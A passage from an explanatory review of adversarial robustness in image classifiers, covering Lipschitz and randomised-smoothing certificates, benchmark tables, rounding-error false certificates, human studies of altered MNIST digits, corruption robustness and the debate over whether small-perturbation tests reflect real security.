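For example, if L is 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. This certifies the image at L2 limits of 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282), but not at 108/255 (0.424). The calculation needs only the scores from one forward pass.

Finding a small enough L is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but often a very large one. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, and the radius in the example shrinks to 0.0003. The real stretch may be much smaller, since the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most.

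Designers avoid this by building networks from layers that cannot increase distances. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Most image classifiers use convolutions to combine information from neighbouring pixels, but Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with shifts. The design works with up to two billion weights, and the largest version reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at an L2 limit of 36/255.

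### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over randomly altered copies described earlier for malware, can turn any classifier into one with a guarantee. For images, the alteration is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 length below

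r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the most probable label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99.

A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The label is easiest to change when a flat boundary, at right angles to the shift, separates the copies with that label from the rest. The formula comes from this worst case. The boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud, so the cloud has to move that far before half of the copies are on the other side.

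The guarantee is statistical because nobody knows p exactly. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepts a 0.1% chance of error. If 9,000 copies get the label "cat", the estimate of p is 0.9, but it could be too high by chance. At this error rate, the lower bound on p is about 0.891, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.61 when σ = 0.5. The proof also applies to a classifier that uses the exact probabilities, while a real one has to vote with a limited number of copies.

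Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the test can only show that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* therefore lets the noise level vary between images. Another common improvement is to remove most of the noise with a diffusion model before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) refined this method and raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at an L2 limit of 1.25.

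Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates too high for security-critical uses. Lowering the rate requires more copies of each image, and certifying an image already takes thousands or tens of thousands of forward passes, so most studies test at most 1,000 images.

### Current certified scores

The L∞ figures in the table come from Melis and colleagues' comparison of June 2026, and the L2 figures come from LipNeXt in January 2026. The LipNeXt network has 512 million weights and was trained partly on images from a diffusion model.

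| Dataset | Norm and limit | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
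| CIFAR-10 | L2, 72/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |

SortNet, which has a bounded Lipschitz constant under L∞, has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison at 8/255 but reaches only 56.94% at 2/255. AD-CERT has the highest at the other three L∞ limits.

Newer training methods have helped mainly at the smaller CIFAR-10 limit, 2/255. Training with intervals alone gives a certified accuracy of 55.99% there, nine points less than AD-CERT. At 8/255 it gives 35.28%, about half a point less. On MNIST at 0.3 it gives 93.80%, and the difference of 18 images is smaller than the standard error of either score.

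Training on synthetic images helps certified networks, as it does adversarially trained ones. For a LipNeXt network with 256 million weights, it raised certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at an L2 limit of 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Without synthetic images, this network was more accurate on clean images than a version a quarter of its size, but had lower certified accuracy at the two larger limits.

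The L2 scores look better partly because all three limits are small, below the usual L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. At 36/255, an attacker restricted to whole pixel levels could change at most 1,296 of an image's 3,072 values, by one level each. If the attacker spread the change evenly over all the values, each would move by only 0.65 of a level, compared with 8 levels under the usual L∞ limit.

Some MNIST papers use an L2 limit of 0.3, which readers can easily confuse with the L∞ limit of 0.3. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 95.40% at L2 0.3. This is higher than AD-CERT's 93.98% at L∞ 0.3 but is a much weaker result, because every perturbation within the L2 limit is also within the L∞ limit, while the L∞ limit allows L2 lengths of up to 8.4, 28 times as long. If every pixel changes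 by the same amount, a proof at L2 0.3 covers changes of only about 0.011 per pixel, or less than three stored levels.

Tobler and colleagues also report that 95.74% of answers, including wrong ones, cannot change. Their certified accuracy is the lower figure because it counts only correct answers.

### Why certified scores are lower than attacked ones

Certified accuracy can fall below accuracy under attack because the proof method is too weak for the network. Certified networks can also be less robust than other networks, because their training has to make proofs possible. Melis and colleagues' results help separate the two effects, since each certified student has the same seven-layer design as its adversarially trained teacher. The table compares students and teachers under the same L∞ limits, using AutoAttack as the attack.

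| Dataset and L∞ limit | Teacher, under attack | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

A student's certified accuracy can understate its true robust accuracy by at most the gap between its two scores. That gap is 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and less than one point in the other rows, so the students' true robust accuracy is known quite precisely. On MNIST at 0.3, the student's certified accuracy is higher than its teacher's accuracy under attack, so training for proofs did not reduce robustness there.

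On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 37.9 points below the record accuracy under attack of 73.71%. Undecided images account for at most 0.9 points of this gap. Another 5.3 points are lost from teacher to student. The remaining 31.7 points are the gap between the teacher and the record holder, a far larger network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Certified training might recover some of these points with a larger network and more data, as the LipNeXt results suggest for L2, but this comparison cannot show how many.

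The split understates the indirect effect of loose bounds. Because interval bounds are loose, certified training has to keep the intervals narrow, which restricts what the network can learn. At 8/255 the student's clean accuracy is 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for its teacher.

Weak proofs are the main problem for the teachers. Melis and colleagues list their certified accuracy as approximately zero because α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Zero successes in ten images is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The teacher for MNIST at 0.1 kept 98.97% accuracy under attack, so most of its answers may well be robust even if nobody can prove it.

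Maleki and colleagues isolated the effect of loose bounds by applying several proof methods to one small MNIST network at an L∞ limit of 0.1. The network's accuracy under PGD was 90.00%.

| Proof method | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds | 12.31% | not given |
| Their method, which also tracks selected pairs of values | 52.31% | 0.31 minutes |
| Semidefinite programming, which tracks all pairs | 86.15% | 329 minutes |

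Every row uses the same network and limit, so the difference of almost 74 points comes entirely from the bounds. The result is unusually favourable to semidefinite programming because the network was trained with a related method. Trying the methods that need less computation first on each wrong class, and speeding up the final stage, gave the same 86.15% in 45 minutes per image.

Certified networks can also lose their guarantees quickly above the limit used in training. One of Maleki and colleagues' MNIST networks, trained for an L∞ limit of 0.1, had a certified accuracy of 94.33% at that limit and 8.00% at 0.15. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 94.67% to 32.00%, so much of the drop in certified accuracy was a real loss of robustness.

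### Rounding errors and false certificates

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart. Adding one million to 0.09 and then subtracting it gives 0.0625, while doing the same to 0.10 gives 0.125. If two class scores are close, rounding errors can reverse their order.

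Murray tested whether such errors can invalidate certificates from the program by Tobler and colleagues. That program calculates its bounds with exact fractions, so any error had to come from the network. Murray searched very close to the decision boundaries of three ordinary networks and found false certificates for all three, but only at L2 limits between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard limits, attacks on the certified test images found no false certificates.

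Murray then made the MNIST network's rounding errors larger by adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer, which makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an L2 limit of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the limit that the network labelled differently. The same change produced at least 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10 at an L2 limit of 0.141, or 7.9% of those issued. All of these images had whole-number pixel levels, so they could be stored in ordinary files.

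A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix the problem, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however small the perturbation is. Murray instead requires the lead over every other class to satisfy

lead > L · ε + E₁ + E₂.

In this formula, L is an upper bound on how fast the lead itself can change, so the factor √2 is not needed. E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error in the lead for the original image, and E₂ is the corresponding bound for every perturbed image within the limit. The program calculates both from the weights, the size of the image and the precision of the arithmetic.

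This stricter test rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard limits. On the ordinary MNIST network, certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17% at L2 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96% at L2 0.141, because the images are large relative to the certified perturbation and the estimated rounding errors are large too. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well tightened the error estimates and raised certified accuracy to 27.52%. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but not the Python program that applies it.

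Programming errors can do more damage than rounding. Tobler and colleagues found a bug in an earlier certification program that made it underestimate the Lipschitz constant of networks with small weights. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network while doubling those of the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 limit of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images it had certified. They wrote their own program in Dafny, a language that checks code against a mathematical specification, to rule out such bugs.

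## What does a robustness score leave out?

A robust accuracy score measures accuracy under one kind of perturbation, up to one size limit, and is valid only if the original label stays correct within that limit. On MNIST, some digits don't meet this condition at the usual limit of 0.3. A high score is also weak evidence that a classifier will handle rotated, foggy or otherwise altered images. Real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small.

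### Turning one digit into another

To measure robust accuracy, a tester assigns the original image's label to the perturbed image and counts any other prediction as an error. Maleki and Adibi (2026) still define "true robust accuracy" this way in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. The method is fair only if people would also give the perturbed image that label.

An ordinary attack changes the classifier's answer while a person still sees the same digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did the reverse on MNIST. They looked for permitted changes that make a person see a different digit, then checked whether classifiers changed their answers too.

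Under L0, where the aim is to change few pixels, their program works as follows:

1. Take the training images of all the other digits and make many versions of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%.
2. Find the version that differs from the test image in the fewest pixels.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half of the range, and group them into clusters.
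4. Copy every possible combination of clusters into the test image.
5. Use a generative model of digits to pick the combination that looks most like a real example of the new digit.

In one example, an 8 and the nearest 3 differ in three clusters of pixels, but changing one cluster is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Leaving out unnecessary clusters halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels.

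Under L∞, the program moves every pixel by at most ε towards its value in a suitable image of another digit. For a 1, the target is always a 7 or a 4. At ε = 0.3, background can darken from 0 to 0.3 and ink can fade from 1 to 0.7. The new digit therefore appears in faint grey strokes, and the parts of the old digit that it doesn't share become paler.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. They all agreed on 98 of the study's 100 unmodified digits. One researcher had also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, under the same limits. The table shows the share of altered digits that people read as a different digit.

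| Measure and limit | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The program's figures understate how many digits can change. At 0.4, a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often.

Some of the figures depend on how the researchers counted. Tramèr and colleagues count a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. By that rule, they report that 55 of the L0 digits changed, 34 kept their label and 18 had no clear label. These add up to 107, but there were only 100 digits. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for L∞ at 0.3. The higher figures probably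 count the most common answer, even if fewer than 70% of people gave it. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, then, a program can change what people see in roughly 14% to 21% of digits.

### Classifiers that do not notice

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several classifiers on the successfully altered digits. The table gives the share of these digits to which each classifier assigned the same label as the people did. Binary ABS and ABS are classifiers from Schott and colleagues that model what each digit looks like.

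| Altered digits | Undefended | Adversarially trained, L∞ 0.3 | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% | 18% |

In the same study, the adversarially trained network kept 92% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.3, but it was wrong about every digit that people read differently at that limit. Both results occur because the network keeps its answer when pixels change within the limit, even if those changes turn the image into a different digit.

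The middle row covers only 21 digits, so the undefended network's 33% is seven digits. Its lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the 2019 version, the undefended network got none of these 21 digits right, and it agreed with people on 54% of the L0 digits, slightly less than the adversarially trained network did. Using a different undefended network could explain the difference between the versions.

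A second experiment in the 2020 study gives better evidence that robust training causes the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design against perturbations with L∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training limit, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

A proof of robustness does not solve this problem, because it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at a perturbation limit of 0.4. On 100 digits altered by a program at that limit, the network gave the original label for 96 but agreed with people on only 63% (their introduction gives 60%). On digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had kept the original label for 63% of the first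 group and 12% of the second, so a network that missed every change would have agreed with them at the same rates.

The same problem must affect newer certified scores. In the comparison described earlier, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3, at 93.98%, so only about 6% of test digits lack a certificate. If people would change their answer for at least 14% of digits, at least 8% of digits have a certificate that covers an image the classifier gets wrong.

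A classifier that always agreed with people would also score poorly. It would change its answer for those 14% to 21% of digits, and the standard test would count each change as an error, so its robust accuracy at 0.3 could be no higher than about 79% to 86%. The network in the MNIST challenge kept 88.00% accuracy under the strongest attack submitted. The human study used only 100 digits, so these limits are rough, but further gains in L∞ robustness on MNIST at 0.3 may no longer mean better recognition of digits.

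Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that thresholds pixel values at 0.5. Grey strokes at 0.4 can make a 1 look like a 4 to a person, but the threshold erases them, so the classifier receives the original 1. Thresholding is so effective against small perturbations because it erases faint changes, but some of those changes are plainly visible to people.

### Features that are too robust

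Networks can ignore visible strokes and still label nearly all ordinary test digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how MNIST was made. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so faint extra strokes hardly ever occur. A network can then rely on patterns that predict the label in MNIST but do not define the digit. For example, the number of dark pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and small changes to the pixels barely affect the count.

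In one artificial dataset, the true label is the sign of one feature, which is always −0.5 or +0.5. A second feature, which is −1 or +1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing. A classifier that uses only the second feature is therefore nearly always right on that data, even if an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature is enough to reverse the true label without changing the classifier's prediction.

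Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite problem in CIFAR-10, where networks relied on useful patterns that were too easy to change. Training on more varied images can help with both problems. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, although those trained for large perturbation limits still agreed less often than an undefended network.

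Replacing L∞ with a measure closer to human perception would also help, but a perfect one is out of reach for now. Under a perfect measure, any image of a 3 would be closer to every other 3 than to any image of another digit. Anyone who had this measure could classify digits perfectly by comparing each image with one example of each class, so finding it is as hard as solving the classification problem.

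The MNIST results do not carry over directly to CIFAR-10, where the usual perturbation limit is much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that L∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another. Some defences aim for robustness at 32/255, which may be too large a limit. The problem is smaller at 8/255, but the human trial described earlier suggests it is probably still present.

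### How far apart are the classes?

Other evidence seems to point the other way. Yang and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 measurement appeared earlier, also measured MNIST. The table gives the smallest L∞ distances they found between an image and a training image with a different label:

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Twice the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.6 |
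| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.063 |

Yang and colleagues give 0.1 as the typical limit on MNIST perturbations, but the classes are far enough apart even for 0.3. Training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, so a simple rule that labels each image according to the nearest class can withstand these perturbations. If each pixel in a training image of a 3 changes by up to 0.3, the result is at most 0.3 from a 3 and at least 0.737 − 0.3 = 0.437 from every training image of another digit, so the rule still labels it "3". The rule makes no errors on the training images, perturbed or not, as long as the perturbation is smaller than half the smallest distance between classes. That limit is about 0.368 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10.

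Yang and colleagues note that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, not every image that could occur. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that separation failed in five, mostly ones with binary features, because examples with very similar features had different labels.

The distances between classes do not show how people would read the images in between. An L∞ distance of 0.737 means that at least one pixel differs by that much, and changing one pixel rarely changes which digit a person sees. An altered 3 can look like a 5 without matching any 5 in the dataset, so a set of grey strokes at 0.3 may be enough. The nearest-class rule would still classify the image as a 3, because the nearest image in the dataset is a 3. The rule therefore makes the same mistake as the certified network. The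 rule's robust accuracy is perfect by the standard definition, but it misclassifies every altered digit that people read as a different digit.

### Other norms, rotations and shifts

The score also doesn't measure robustness to changes outside the tested limit, where accuracy can drop sharply. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, the adversarially trained MNIST network that kept 92% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.3 kept only 7% at 0.4. Its accuracy was 0% when the attacker could change any 25 pixels by any amount. A network trained against L2 perturbations of length 2 kept 40% accuracy on the 25-pixel test but only 1% at an L∞ limit of 0.3.

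A defender can train on several kinds of perturbation at once, as *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) did on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The resulting networks were more accurate against the whole set of attacks than any network trained on one kind, but the defender still has to know beforehand which kinds to include.

A robustness score at 8/255 does not cover scaling, rotations or shifts. Moving a picture by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but at a sharp edge it can turn a white pixel black, an L∞ change of 1. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every CIFAR-10 test image and found that none of the resulting images lay within the usual perturbation limits around its original.

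*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) introduced a standard test for rotations and shifts. The attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% in each direction. The attack tries 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations, and needs no gradients. In a similar test, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 94.6% on clean images to 0.2% when the attacker chose the worst combination. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised the latter figure to 73.9%, with clean accuracy at 95.0%. Unlike robustness to L∞ perturbations, robustness to rotations and shifts did not lower clean accuracy here, but it required separate training.

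### Fog, blur and noise

Many changes to an image involve no attacker. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 main types of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, at several levels of severity. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on these images. The table gives the average and some of the individual results.

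| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |

The average doesn't show that adversarial training raised accuracy on eight types of corruption and lowered it on seven, including a drop of nearly 18 percentage points for fog.

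*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Noise mainly adds high frequencies, which are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the picture. Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to high frequencies, which helps against noise but leaves the network more dependent on the low frequencies that fog disturbs.

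Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images takes less computation than adversarial training and has a similar benefit. In the 2019 comparison, it beat adversarial training on the CIFAR-10-C average but did worse on blurred images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) improved the method by adding noise to only half of the images, which raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. Every method it tested still did poorly on fog and contrast.

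Robustness certificates cover smaller perturbations on corrupted images. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), one classifier's average certified radius, the size of perturbation the certificate covers, was 0.448 on images with Gaussian noise, 0.187 on foggy images and 0.137 on images with altered contrast.

### Random instead of worst-case noise

Even within the limit, robust accuracy describes only the worst perturbation. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also measures how often a classifier stays correct when each pixel changes by a random amount. Its public ranking covers 229 networks. The table shows results for one design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the average share of random perturbations that leave the answer correct, counting only images that the network labels correctly before perturbation.

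| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Random, up to 0.03 | Random, up to 0.08 | Random, up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.32% | – | 99.41% | 96.22% | 85.32% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% |

AutoAttack fools the ordinary network on every image, but random perturbations of about the same size rarely do. For about 90% of the images the network labels correctly, at least 99% of random perturbations up to 0.03 leave its answer unchanged. Harmful perturbations within the limit are therefore rare, and an attacker has to search to find them.

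Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves robustness to random noise as a free by-product, and that separate methods for this purpose may have little practical value. Their way of counting favours that conclusion, because the adversarially trained network's additional errors on clean images drop out of the comparison. Multiplying each figure by clean accuracy puts those errors back:

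| Training | Random, up to 0.03 | Random, up to 0.08 | Random, up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

By this count, the network trained with Gaussian noise is the best or equal best at every level in the table. Adversarial training is still valuable against an attacker, but someone who expects only moderate random noise would do better with Gaussian noise training, which also takes less compute.

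### Do real attackers make small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that the standard test has little to do with security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and could not find a convincing one. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate it. Spammers design their images from scratch. Malware authors can make any change that keeps their programs working. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

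Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. In the first, they changed the background freely but left every pixel within two pixels of the ink unchanged. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy was 0%. In the second, they drew a line across the digit at a random position and angle. They needed a median of only six attempts to cause an error, without access to the network's weights.

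An attacker who can choose any image can simply submit unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on unmodified images make it easier. In the PRBench results, the ordinary ResNet-18 mislabels 5.15% of unmodified images, so the attacker would need about 19 attempts on average. The adversarially trained version mislabels 16.17%, so the attacker would need about six.

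Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his co-authors on this point in a separate section. He argues that security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat errors, as well as on how common they are. FGSM reliably produces errors in most undefended networks, even though these errors make up a negligible part of all possible images. He recommends estimating how often attackers will appear and choosing a classifier accordingly.

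For the ResNet-18 networks, if a share p of all images comes from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack, the ordinary network's accuracy is 94.85% × (1 − p), and the adversarially trained network's is 83.83% × (1 − p) + 46.34% × p. The two are equal when p is about 19%. Below that, the ordinary network makes fewer errors. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so adversarial training could be justified at a much lower share where one successful attack does great harm.

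### The case for a toy problem

In *Position* (2026, first released in 2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues defend the small-perturbation problem on different grounds. They think security research on large language models has become too vague to show clear progress. Researchers in that field have no agreed definition of a harmful answer, no natural limit on what an attacker may type, and no reliable way to search for the worst input. With image classifiers, an attack succeeds if the label is wrong, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, and researchers can use gradients to guide the search.

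Some researchers accept that robustness to small perturbations is not enough for security, but regard it as necessary. They argue that if the field can't solve a problem this simple and precise after a decade of work, it has little hope of solving harder and vaguer ones. On this view, the low scores on CIFAR-10 are informative even if real attackers never change pixels by 8/255.

The argument that classifiers need to be robust depends on the perturbation limit. A classifier needs to be robust only to perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged, and on MNIST some perturbations within the 0.3 limit change it. In those cases, the standard test marks a classifier wrong for giving the label a person would give. The argument is much stronger for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, because most perturbed images still show the same object.

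Goodfellow and colleagues originally proposed small perturbations as an easy test problem, hoping that solutions would also work on other problems. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that they will, arguing in their 2018 paper that the best defences are optimised for the test itself and do not carry over. The results for fog, 25-pixel changes and lines drawn across digits support this view, although adversarial training does carry over to several kinds of noise and blur.

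As an alternative, Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting many kinds of change that preserve an image's content, leaving some out of training, and testing on the ones left out. This test is easier to run reliably because it does not require finding the worst perturbation, but it can therefore miss weaknesses that only a search would reveal. The ordinary network, for example, has 97.64% accuracy under random noise and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Gilmer and colleagues concede that random changes usually do less damage than computed ones, and they do not expect their proposal to stop a clever attacker.

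Rando and colleagues also raise an objection to their own position, that research on language models may look messier because it finally deals with real attackers instead of an academic exercise. They answer that both kinds of work are legitimate, but that each paper should state whether it aims to protect a real system or to improve scientific understanding. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2018 that researchers present defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning and not to security.
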